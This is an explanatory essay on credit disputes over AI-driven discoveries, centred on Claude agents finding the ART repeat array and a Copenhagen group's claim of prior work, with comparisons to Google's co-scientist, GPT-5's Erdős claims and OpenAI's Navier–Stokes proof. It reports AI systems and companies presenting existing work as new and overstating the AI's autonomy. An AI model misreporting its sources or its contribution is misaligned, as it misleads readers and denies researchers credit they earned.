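| Citations in five years | 29 | 23 |
| Among the most cited 10% of papers that year | 15% | 11% |

The second team's journal also had an impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, that was 0.19 standard deviations lower. The 21% loss of citations still leaves the second team with about 44% of the pair's total, far from winner-takes-all. Most of the loss comes from publishing in a lower-impact journal, since the gap is only about 4% among papers in the same journal.

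The 822 biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse, guessing that a scooped paper would get 59% fewer citations. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

One race in the study resembles Mestre's account. A team at Leiden University collected its data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden did and published in *Science*. The Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39 citations in five years, compared with 52 for Irvine's. Having the data first didn't give Leiden priority. However, Leiden deposited its structure before the archive released Irvine's, which is good evidence that it had done the work independently. The Copenhagen group has not pointed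 to a comparable deposit.

The averages probably understate what Mestre's group stands to lose, because the scooped teams in the main study had already finished their structures. Other teams that learned they had been scooped while still working took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams scooped after depositing. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper whose authors had been scooped before submitting it.

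Reputation also affects credit. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it got 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. Anthropic is new to phage biology, but newspapers on several continents covered its announcement, which is attention few scientific papers get. Being beaten also reduced citations to later papers by 34% for novices, compared with 16% for veterans, and Mestre was recently still completing his doctorate.

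On the other hand, a protein's structure has more or less one right answer, so a second paper on it adds little, whereas ART still has no known function. Many of the teams scooped midway added more analysis of what their protein does, and some used the first team's results to do so. The Copenhagen group could do the same, and explaining the mechanism may bring more credit than spotting the pattern.

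### Šikšnys's rejected paper

The Lithuanian biochemist Virginijus Šikšnys submitted a paper showing how Cas9 cuts DNA two months before Doudna and Charpentier submitted theirs, but theirs was published first. The geneticist Eric Lander gives the dates in "The Heroes of CRISPR" (2016). Šikšnys sent his paper to *Cell* on 6 April 2012. *Cell* rejected it six days later without sending it to reviewers, and on 21 May he submitted a shorter version to *PNAS*. Doudna and Charpentier submitted their paper to *Science* on 8 June. *Science* published it online on 28 June, and *PNAS* published Šikšnys's paper on 4 September.

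Šikšnys submitted his paper two months before Doudna and Charpentier submitted theirs, but it was published two months after theirs. Doudna and Charpentier won the Nobel, although Šikšnys shared the 2018 Kavli Prize in Nanoscience with them. The delay doesn't fully explain the difference in recognition, because Doudna and Charpentier had also identified a second RNA that Cas9 needs and joined the two RNAs into a single guide, which made the system much easier to use.

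Šikšnys lost priority, but he could still claim to have reached the result independently because journals had recorded the dates and the paper was published. A manuscript that the Copenhagen group had sent to a journal before 23 September would support the same claim for Mestre, and a dissertation already with his examiners might too. Mestre could also have posted a preprint on bioRxiv, an option Šikšnys lacked because the server opened only in late 2013. A preprint from the summer of 2026 would have given Mestre's group priority over Anthropic.

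### Rules that help the second group

Some journals have reduced the penalty for publishing second. In *The importance of being second*, the PLOS Biology Staff Editors (2018) formally opened their journal to papers that confirm or extend a recent study. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021).

Under PLOS's *Complementary Research*, editors won't hold a rival paper or preprint against a group's submission if the rival work appeared after the submission or up to six months before it. Mestre's group would have until about 11 April 2027 to submit a paper on the array, counting from the bioRxiv posting, or until about 23 March if PLOS counted from the report on Anthropic's website. The policy offers no other protection, and it is most useful to a group that had nearly finished when the rival work appeared.

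At EMBO Press, protection starts when a group posts a preprint or submits its paper. The Copenhagen group is not known to have done either before September, so this rule doesn't protect it against Anthropic's report. The rule would still protect the group against later papers, possibly including the journal version of Anthropic's report. Review Commons, which reviews preprints for a consortium of 17 journals, secures similar protection from the day of posting. eLife has told authors that it won't reject a paper because a competitor published while the paper was under review, but this also requires an earlier submission.

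Under these policies, preprints count as evidence of priority. Sara Monaco, the managing editor of Review Commons, says in EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* that in a priority dispute a preprint is "not neutral, it's an advantage". Anthropic has that advantage in this dispute.

Anthropic could also cite Mestre's work as a personal communication, and he would have good reason to agree. The citation would link his group to ART in the scientific record, but it wouldn't give the group priority, because readers couldn't check the group's findings.

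Joint publication would give the Copenhagen group more credit. Rival teams sometimes agree to submit together, and a journal prints their papers back to back so that later authors cite both. For ART, this would split the credit almost evenly. The group would need to write a manuscript, and Anthropic would need to consent. Anthropic would gain little credit by agreeing, but it would gain independent confirmation of its finding.

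### Priority and plagiarism

Priority rules determine who gets credit among people who each found something honestly. Research-integrity rules govern how people obtain findings, and they protect unpublished work much more strongly.

The US Office of Research Integrity quotes a 1999 government definition of plagiarism as taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. The definition explicitly includes material that someone saw while confidentially reviewing a manuscript or grant proposal. So a scientist who takes an idea from a colleague's draft can't defend this by saying the colleague hadn't published.

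Even casual help deserves credit. The Office gives the example of Alan Gilchrist, who studied how people perceive shades of grey. In a 1979 article in *Scientific American*, he thanked John Robinson, a local plumber, for helping him develop a lead. Robinson had made a useful suggestion in conversation.

What Anthropic owes Mestre therefore depends on whether it used his chats. If its scientists and its model found ART independently, Anthropic owes him no share of the credit for the discovery, though it should stop implying that nobody had noticed the array if he shows that his group had. Nobody has produced evidence that an employee read his chats and steered the agents. If one did, Anthropic would owe his group credit for the finding and a correction to the paper, even though it published first.

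A missing credit alone would not be enough for a formal finding of misconduct. US federal rules require that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and Danish law requires intent or gross negligence. The US rules cover research with federal support, so they would probably not apply to work that a company paid for itself.

### If only the model had access

Suppose instead that Mestre's chats influenced the model and nobody at Anthropic knew. Then no one would have taken the group's idea on purpose, but it would still have contributed to a finding credited to other people.

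The nearest human equivalent is cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. The Office of Research Integrity mentions George Harrison, whose song "My Sweet Lord" resembled an earlier hit by the Chiffons. In 1976 a US court held that Harrison had infringed copyright, though it accepted that he had copied subconsciously. Copyright doesn't cover scientific ideas, but the case shows that someone can be held responsible for copying unintentionally.

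In a gentler example from Merton, the statistician W. Allen Wallis co-wrote a textbook that numbered its tables by page, which he thought was a new idea. An economist wrote to tell him that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that he almost certainly had the handbook in his office and didn't remember opening it, but that there was "a real possibility" he had once looked at it and forgotten.

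The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. Wallis might have read the handbook himself, whereas Anthropic's scientists would never have seen the chats, so they are even less to blame. The more important difference seems to be that Anthropic can search its training data, while nobody could search Wallis's memory. The company had no particular reason to look until Mestre objected. Since 27 September it has had a named researcher and a specific claim, and declining to check would be hard to excuse. If its denial that it trained Claude on user transcripts rests on a proper check, it has already done most of what this duty requires.

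If a search found the group's material, Anthropic should say so in the paper and withdraw the claim that Claude was first to notice the array. Whether it should also share credit for the discovery depends on whether the material helped, which is much harder to establish. The six authors would have made an innocent mistake, provided they corrected it.

Anthropic might argue that users who left training switched on had agreed to the use of their data, but this would only answer a complaint about consent, not one about credit. Scientists are free to read published papers and still have to cite them. A better argument is that a model learns from millions of people, too many to acknowledge. This is reasonable for general knowledge, but less so for one group's unpublished finding that a company then announces as new.

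### The comparison with patents

Until March 2013, US patent law was closer to what Mestre wants. It gave a patent to the first person to invent something, and rivals could use laboratory notebooks to prove an earlier date. The University of California and the Broad Institute fought over CRISPR patents under those rules. Dated Slack messages about the repeats might have been useful evidence in such a case.

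The United States now favours the first inventor to file, as most other countries already did. Confidential work is generally not "prior art", the existing knowledge that can block a patent, so an unpublished draft in Copenhagen wouldn't normally stop somebody else's application. The first to file doesn't always get the scientific credit. Vilnius University applied for a patent on Šikšnys's work in March 2012, about two months before the University of California's first application.

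An exception applies when an applicant got the invention from somebody else. In a US derivation proceeding, a rival applicant must show that he had the idea first and communicated it to the person named as inventor. Mestre would struggle to show the second part if he had told only Claude, because US law requires inventors to be human, so Claude couldn't be the person named. He might do better under another provision. If someone publishes an invention obtained "directly or indirectly" from its inventor, the publication doesn't count against an application the inventor files within a year. "Indirectly" might cover a leak through a model, but Mestre would still have to prove the leak.

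Neither side could currently get a US patent for finding the array. As Hill and Stein note, a 2013 Supreme Court ruling bars patents on naturally occurring genes. An engineered tool based on ART could qualify, but the patent would go to the tool's inventor, even if that person had no part in finding the repeats.

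## How credit is divided between the model and the people

Anthropic names Claude as the discoverer of ART in the headline of its announcement, but the technical report has six authors, all people. Both attributions could be fair, since the agents and the people did different parts of the work.

### What people did before the search

The human researchers chose the subject of the search. Yoon and colleagues write that they picked reverse transcriptases (RTs) to test whether agents could automate genome mining (searching DNA databases for new genes) and whether a model reading the data would also notice anomalies that ordinary software misses. So they were hoping for something like ART before the search began, although nothing suggests that they expected repeats.

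The agents also started from prepared data, the database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Clustering saves a lot of computation because a program can compare an enzyme with one representative of each cluster instead of with every member. Before the first agent ran, somebody had to decide how similar two proteins must be to share a cluster, and then compute the clusters.

The agents were instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running in what Yoon and colleagues call an "autonomous harness". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, returns the results to it and keeps it running. A good harness lets an agent work for hours on a single instruction, so whoever built this one deserves some credit for how little help the agents needed.

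### What the agents did

The search ran "without human intervention" until the agents delivered their written reports, according to the technical report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Anthropic's two documents give slightly different figures for the search.

| | Announcement | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 950 agents | 949 sessions |
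| Tokens | 210 million | 215.6 million |
| Time | 21 hours | 21.5 hours |
| RTs collected | More than 200,000 | About 200,000 clusters |
| Candidates | 3,500 systems | 3,564 families of possible partner genes |
| Written reports | 20 | 19 |

The announcement's numbers look like rounded versions of the report's, and the differences don't affect anyone's share of the credit. A session is one run of the model, so "950 agents" needn't mean that 950 copies worked at once throughout. In Constantin's account of the technical report, the 3,564 are families of neighbouring genes, which the agents reached by moving from listing enzymes to scoring the genes beside them. The announcement's fall from 200,000 to 3,500 makes it look as if they had thrown out 98% of the enzymes instead.

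The agents then wrote up only about one candidate in 190. Recul reports that, according to Anthropic, the agents used their own judgment about which candidates looked interesting. That judgment mattered most at this step.

Reading 215.6 million tokens, at about three-quarters of a word each, would take a person about five years full-time, so nobody could have followed all of it closely. That fits the claim that people stayed out of the search, though someone could have stepped in at a few important moments without reading the rest.

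The agent said it could see the repeats "by eye." A model reads DNA as text, so the agent noticed a recurring string of letters without first running a program to look for repeats. Gary Benson published a popular program of this kind, Tandem Repeats Finder, in 1999, and a biologist could have run it on the DNA next to every known RT. Detecting the array therefore took no rare ability. The agent's contribution was to read that stretch of DNA and decide the repeats were worth following up. As far as anyone has reported, nobody had told it to look for them.

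### What people did afterwards

Human reviewers read the agents' reports, and presumably people chose ART from among them for further work. People arguing over autonomy rarely mention this choice, but it matters because no one follows up an agent's report on a strange array if the reviewer puts it aside.

In a second phase of computer work, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", according to the technical report as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The people asked the questions, and Claude worked like a junior bioinformatician under a senior scientist. In biology, a person in that role would normally be listed as an author.

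People also did all the laboratory work, which showed that the array produces short RNAs. Amodei thinks the model could eventually operate the instruments, but the company isn't letting it do so yet, according to Bot Mutiny.

### How Anthropic described the division

Anthropic writes in its announcement that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists" and that the scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". This account leaves out the analysis that the authors directed, so it isn't accurate for the project as a whole, though it may be for the moment of discovery.

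Elsewhere in the same post, however, Anthropic says it wants to develop a new kind of biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process", and in the next paragraph it writes that Claude "autonomously discovered" ART. The first phrase may describe a plan for the future and the second this one search, but a reader could easily think both describe the same work.

Amodei's phrase "Claude-led discovery" is vaguer. The leader of a scientific project usually chooses the question, but here people chose it. His other description, that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely", is better because it implies that people contributed to the finding as well as the testing.

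张 gives the most modest account of the AI's role. In it, Anthropic said the AI only retrieved data, screened candidates and organised hypotheses. The company also hoped such searches could cut weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. If so, the agents did work that experts already knew how to do, but much faster. The article's headline was still about AI agents discovering the system autonomously.

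### Whether experts had already done the hard part

Mestre objects that people had given Claude a narrow problem and data that experts had already processed. This objection is stronger for the enzyme than for the repeats. Choosing reverse transcriptases and sorting proteins into clusters brought the agents close to ART's enzyme, which earlier studies had already identified. But the repeat array encodes no protein, so a database of protein clusters couldn't have contained it, and an agent had to go back to the raw DNA to find it.

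The wording of the prompt could change this assessment, as an earlier Anthropic project shows. In August 2026 the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets, with "minimal human involvement" beyond the prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) explains in a footnote that this involvement consisted of approving some of Claude's requests, fixing infrastructure problems and ordering the finished designs for testing. According to another footnote, the prompt was roughly 30,000 tokens long, about the length of a short book.

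*Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) recommends reading that prompt, which covers which tools to use and when, what tends to go wrong, how to filter designs and which scores to trust. Claude got its results by running specialist models that protein designers already use every day. People therefore contributed a lot of expertise before the run, though they did very little during it. Horsman thinks the real innovation is that someone who isn't a protein designer can now run such a campaign in ordinary language. He also praises Anthropic for releasing the prompt and the data.

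For ART, Constantin mentions a single research brief, and 张 sums it up in one sentence. Neither description reveals whether the prompt was one line or 30,000 tokens long. If the brief told the agents to read the DNA around each enzyme and report anything odd, much of the credit for noticing the array belongs to whoever wrote that instruction. It would also help to know whether this was the first attempt. A team that repeats a search and rewrites the prompt each time gives the model a lot of direction, and the log of the final run would show none of it.

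Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, gives more credit to the people. According to Recul, he said AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Their earlier work supports him. The Innovative Genomics Institute lists a Peter H. Yoon, very probably the same person, as first author of a 2024 paper in *Science* with Jennifer Doudna on ancestral forms of the CRISPR enzyme Cas13. Yoon hoped at the time that AI tools would advance enough for such discoveries to no longer need additional specialised resources. "Bridge RNAs direct programmable recombination of target and donor DNA", a 2024 paper in *Nature*, lists three authors with the same names as the ART authors Durrant, Perry and Athukoralage. It describes a mobile piece of bacterial DNA that makes its own non-coding RNA, which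 guides an enzyme to its targets. Few people would be better at recognising a promising report about an enzyme with odd non-coding DNA beside it.

"Grunt work" is a good description of collecting 200,000 clusters and scoring their neighbours, but a less accurate one of noticing the repeats. Yoon and colleagues describe expert inspection of sequences as the bottleneck in this kind of research because it doesn't scale with the data, and the agent was inspecting a sequence when it saw the repeats. Finkelstein could reply that inspection is only useful "when orchestrated by experts". Someone could test that by having a person with no training in biology write a one-line brief for the same agents, using the same database. If the agents found ART again, the experts' main contribution would have been recognising its value afterwards.

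### Scales for reporting autonomy

Mathematicians have had the same argument about AI proofs, and some have proposed a standard way to report who did what. Feng, Trinh, Bingham and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper about a mathematics agent called Aletheia. Each result gets a letter and a number. The letter is H for primarily human work with minor help from AI, C for collaboration, or A for essentially autonomous work by AI. The number runs from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough, with 2 for publishable research.

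It is useful to rate an AI's autonomy separately from the importance of its result because headlines tend to merge them. An AI that solves a trivial problem without help would earn an A0. The DeepMind team rated a calculation of certain constants in arithmetic geometry as autonomous and publishable, and a paper on networks as a publishable collaboration. It put none of its own results at level 3 or 4.

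The team also proposes "human-AI interaction cards". A card lists the important exchanges in order, showing what the people asked and what the AI produced. It can also link to the full prompts and outputs. Without a card, readers have to trust the authors' choice of letter.

Another scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. People were apparently observers during the 21.5 hours of the ART search, the role that gives an agent the most autonomy. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research by AI, asked authors to score each stage separately: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. The scores ran from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI, with cut-offs at 50% and 95%. It isn't clear how to measure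 such percentages for a hypothesis, but scoring by stage suits a project like ART, in which the division of labour kept changing.

DeepMind's letters work for this too, although the team designed them for whole results.

| Step in the ART project | Who did it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing RTs, preparing the clusters and writing the prompt | People | H |
| Collecting RTs and scoring possible partner genes | Agents | A |
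| Noticing the repeats, counting them and checking the literature | One agent | A |
| Writing the reports | Agents | A |
| Choosing ART for further work | Presumably people, relying on the agents' reports | C |
| Further analysis | Authors directed, Claude wrote and ran the code | C |
| Laboratory tests | People | H |

The project as a whole is a C, but the initial find alone could reasonably get an A. People posed the mathematics problems that Aletheia solved, and the DeepMind team still counted some of the solutions as autonomous, so by that convention a narrow brief doesn't rule out an A. In one way the ART agents had more freedom, because they had to decide for themselves what was interesting, whereas a mathematics problem fixes what counts as an answer.

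The number is harder to assign. A 2 seems fair if a journal accepts the paper, but someone who agrees with Harrington that finding an odd cluster is the easy part might prefer a 1.

An interaction card for ART would fit on a page or two. The most useful entries would be the full prompt, the reviewers' reasons for choosing ART, and the instructions the authors gave during the second phase. Mestre and Finkelstein could then judge how much people contributed.

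### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many biology journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data and analysis, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Claude would probably meet the condition on contribution, and it could certainly help write the paper. But it can't be accountable in any way that has consequences for it. The ICMJE tells researchers not to list chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

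The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position in 2023. It adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

*Nature* and *Science* ruled out AI authors in January 2023, the same month Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* that at least four papers and preprints had credited ChatGPT as an author. *Science* at first also banned AI-written text, but later allowed it if authors disclosed it. Elsevier, which publishes *Cell*, also bars AI authors and asks for disclosure. Yoon and colleagues followed the usual rules by listing six people and no model, so a journal could consider their paper without changing the byline.

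### The conference that required AI authors and the paper signed by Claude

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 and organised by James Zou of Stanford and colleagues, instead required every paper to have an AI as its first author. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and people could be co-authors and co-reviewers. The conference accepted 48 papers. Such a rule gives researchers no reason to play down what the AI did, whereas a ban on AI authors might give them one.

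Ten weeks after announcing ART, Anthropic went further. On 2 December 2026 it posted a five-page mathematics paper signed by Claude on the invariant subspace problem, according to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026). The decades-old problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

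There is a good reason to treat that paper differently from the one on ART. Journals want accountable authors partly because readers have to take so much on trust. With a formal proof, readers can run a proof checker to confirm that the theorem is true without trusting the author. No program can confirm that the short RNAs in the ART report came from the experiments it describes, so someone has to be accountable for them.

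A proof checker can't detect whether an author took the idea from someone else, which is the kind of question Mestre is asking.

### Whether Claude should have signed the ART paper

The argument for listing Claude is mainly about honesty. Scientists use the author list to tell readers who did the work, and anyone who saw only the six names would assume that one of those people had spotted the array. If a postdoc had spotted it and been left off the list, biologists would call that ghost authorship and regard it as misconduct. Human authors don't all answer for the whole of a paper, either. Journals sometimes list people who died before publication, and members of very large collaborations can't vouch for every part of the work.

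But when an author has died, the other authors can still answer questions, and the person who died was accountable while doing the work, which Claude never was. Even if Claude were an author of the ART paper, Mestre would still have to take his complaint to Anthropic, because a model can't reliably report what it learned from whom.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in crediting Claude. It sells Claude, so naming it as a discoverer is partly advertising, regardless of who found the repeats. That credit would leave out the people whose published work the model learned from, who very probably include Mestre.

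For ART, the case against listing Claude as an author seems stronger, mostly because of the laboratory work and the unresolved complaint. Yoon and colleagues could still describe what Claude did. Many journals print a statement of each author's contribution using CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as conceptualisation, investigation and software. A paragraph in the same terms could credit Claude with most of the investigation during the search and with the code afterwards, and credit the people with choosing the enzyme, directing the later analysis and doing the experiments. This would be more precise than the paper's title, which names only "autonomous AI agents" as the discoverers of the enzymes.

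## Other AI results of 2025 and 2026 whose credit was disputed

Google and OpenAI have been involved in similar disputes over credit. These concerned a hypothesis about phages, a list of old mathematical problems, and two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Outsiders could check most of these cases much more thoroughly than anyone has yet checked Mestre's.

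### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a set of agents built on its Gemini model that propose and rank research hypotheses. One of the tests came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London who works on a subject close to ART. His group studies pieces of DNA in bacteria that use phages to spread. A phage particle has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. The pieces of DNA Penadés studies make their own shells but no tails, and he wanted to know why nearly identical ones occur in many bacterial species.

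Penadés's group had already found an answer, after about ten years of work, but had not published it. The shells pick up tails from the phages of various species, and the tail determines which bacterium receives the DNA. Penadés put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later it ranked the same explanation first. He told the BBC that he had written to Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

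A month later, Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group about how these elements take tails from phages in order to spread. The group had believed that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The co-scientist had to drop that assumption, a real step but a much smaller one than ten years of work suggests. Le Page thought the system might simply have overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published and credited the system with putting them together.

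Google had nothing to retract, because the full answer had not been published, but the coverage was misleading. The BBC reported in its headline that AI had cracked in two days a problem that took scientists years, and readers would not have guessed from it that the group's earlier paper contained much of the solution.

The match surprised Penadés so much that he suspected Google had seen his files, but the most likely source was something he had published. Mestre's published papers on bacterial reverse transcriptases could have helped Claude in the same way, though they don't describe the array. Le Page could identify the source in Penadés's case because he knew what the co-scientist had received, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this for ART without the full prompt.

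### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which his site listed as "open" only because he wasn't aware of a solution.

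Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, the mathematicians who ran the searches, had accurately said that the problems were listed as open, but colleagues left out that qualification when they repeated the news. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had correctly praised GPT-5 a few days earlier for finding a 20-year-old solution to another Erdős problem. He then posted that two researchers had solved ten Erdős problems over a weekend with its help. After Bloom objected, Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts. Bubeck said he hadn't meant to mislead anyone and that finding papers that contain existing solutions is difficult too.

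He had a point, because a solution in an obscure paper that uses different terminology is of little use to people who don't know it exists. But finding such a paper is a different achievement from solving the problem, and the credit for the solutions in these papers belongs to the people who wrote them.

Anthropic's claim that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" ART's features has the same weakness as the word "open" on Bloom's site, because both depend on what somebody happened to know. Bloom could point to the papers within hours, but no critic has publicly named a paper that describes the array.

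### How often AI-written research has an uncredited source

The Erdős episode was one hasty mistake, but Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science tried to measure how often language models present existing work as new in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work that each one resembled. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) either paraphrased an earlier paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these matches with the source papers' authors. The documents did not acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors mostly missed the copying because the wording was new.

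What the experts were asked to do matters as much as the percentage. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had earlier recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write ideas and to rate human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The raters found the AI's ideas more novel. An expert rating an idea for novelty compares it with work that comes to mind, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched for a source. Feng Zhang's remark that ART was "genuinely intriguing" is closer to a rating. It would be stronger evidence of novelty if Anthropic had asked him to look for an earlier description.

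Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart (2025) found one reason an AI system can miss its own sources. They tested the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI program that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. It checked for novelty with simple keyword searches and classified some well-established techniques as new, including one for training a neural network on small batches of data. The ART agent's literature search could have failed in the same way.

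*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Tony Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Google DeepMind team behind the mathematics agent Aletheia ran its AI on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of the candidate answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the correct ones answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. The team knew about the 2025 embarrassment and checked carefully, and it found that eight of the 13 already had a solution in print and five seemed to be new.

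Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without anyone recognising it. This describes Mestre's worry more closely than "copying" does, except that the source would be a private chat instead of a paper.

None of these rates applies directly to ART. Gupta and Pruthi studied proposals, which a model can write without looking at any data, whereas the ART agent was reading real DNA, and anybody can verify that the repeats are there. The array can't be a paraphrase of somebody's paper, but the idea of looking for it, or the judgment that it was interesting, may have an earlier source.

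### OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down (a "singularity" or "blow-up"). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a formal version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The official problem offers four statements to prove, A to D, and OpenAI proved C and D, in which an outside force pushes on the fluid.

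OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August and set it to work on all the open problems. About 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof in some 88 hours. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who formulated the official problem, confirmed that the result meets its requirements, according to Yaktu's *OpenAI corrige son annonce sur Navier-Stokes après la contestation de mathématiciens* (2026).

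Two separate complaints followed, one about published work and one about private work. Press summaries often combined them.

### The missing citations

The complaint about published work concerned Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Spanish mathematicians who had spent years constructing blow-ups with an external force. Their forces were rough, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the strategy of OpenAI's proof as "closely related" to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and a third mathematician, Fan Zheng.

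The version of OpenAI's paper that the society read cited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but the original did not. The mathematician Emily Riehl compared her memory of the first PDF with copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Riehl (2026) wrote the next morning that OpenAI had replaced the original file, which was a page shorter, at 19:09 GMT on the day of the announcement.

The web announcement took longer to correct. A copy from 9 September thanks "mathematicians and AI researchers" in general and names neither of the two. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026), a paper on measuring the difference between formal proofs, cites the page as updated on 10 September. The same day, the Spanish news agency EFE reported that OpenAI had corrected itself and cited the two men's work (*OpenAI rectifica y cita las contribuciones de dos matemáticos españoles*, Público, 2026).

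Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa welcomed the recognition, according to ABC Color's *Matemáticos españoles celebran reconocimiento OpenAI para resolver 'problema del milenio'* (2026). The headline of Europa Press' *Luis Martínez Zoroa, clave en la resolución de uno de los Problemas* (2026) quotes Martínez-Zoroa as saying that plagiarism "would be a very strong word". María Victoria Otero, who heads Spain's Royal Mathematical Society, said there would have been no proof without him and Córdoba, according to Europa Press' *Los matemáticos, ante la resolución del problema Navier-Stokes* (2026).

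Otero was speaking up for members of her own society, and her claim of "no proof" is hard to establish, because 10,000 agents might have found another way. But her main point is well supported, both by the European society's statement and by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on a closely related problem and credits the basic idea of his own work to the same two men.

It is fairly easy to see why OpenAI missed the earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck said his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, which he offered as evidence that it couldn't have contributed to the mathematics. This lack of expertise also means that nobody on the team was well placed to recognise whose strategy the agents had followed. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they probably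 had access to the relevant papers, and asking for a list of the closest earlier work would have cost little compared with the search, which cost millions of dollars.

### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the complaint about private work. They had worked together for about a year without official backing from either employer, using Claude, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and other models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) dates their main results to 15 August, with a formal check in Lean a week later. They had proved blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They announced the proof late on 7 September, and OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

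Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether those sessions could have reached OpenAI's model, and whether the company had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work. He also found it suspicious that OpenAI had used an external force, since he knew of almost nobody else working on the problem that way. He did not claim to know that OpenAI had used their data.

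OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed". It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Anthropic has not made a similar concession about ART. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. TNW notes that it would help to know which products and plans the pair had used. The same information is missing for Mestre.

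The timing makes it barely possible that the model was trained on the pair's drafts. The pair had their key proof on 15 August. OpenAI began training the new model 13 days later and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the search. Drafts from that summer could have entered the training data if OpenAI processed them quickly. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run without live web access. This makes it less likely that someone fetched the drafts during the search, but the model could already have learned from them in training.

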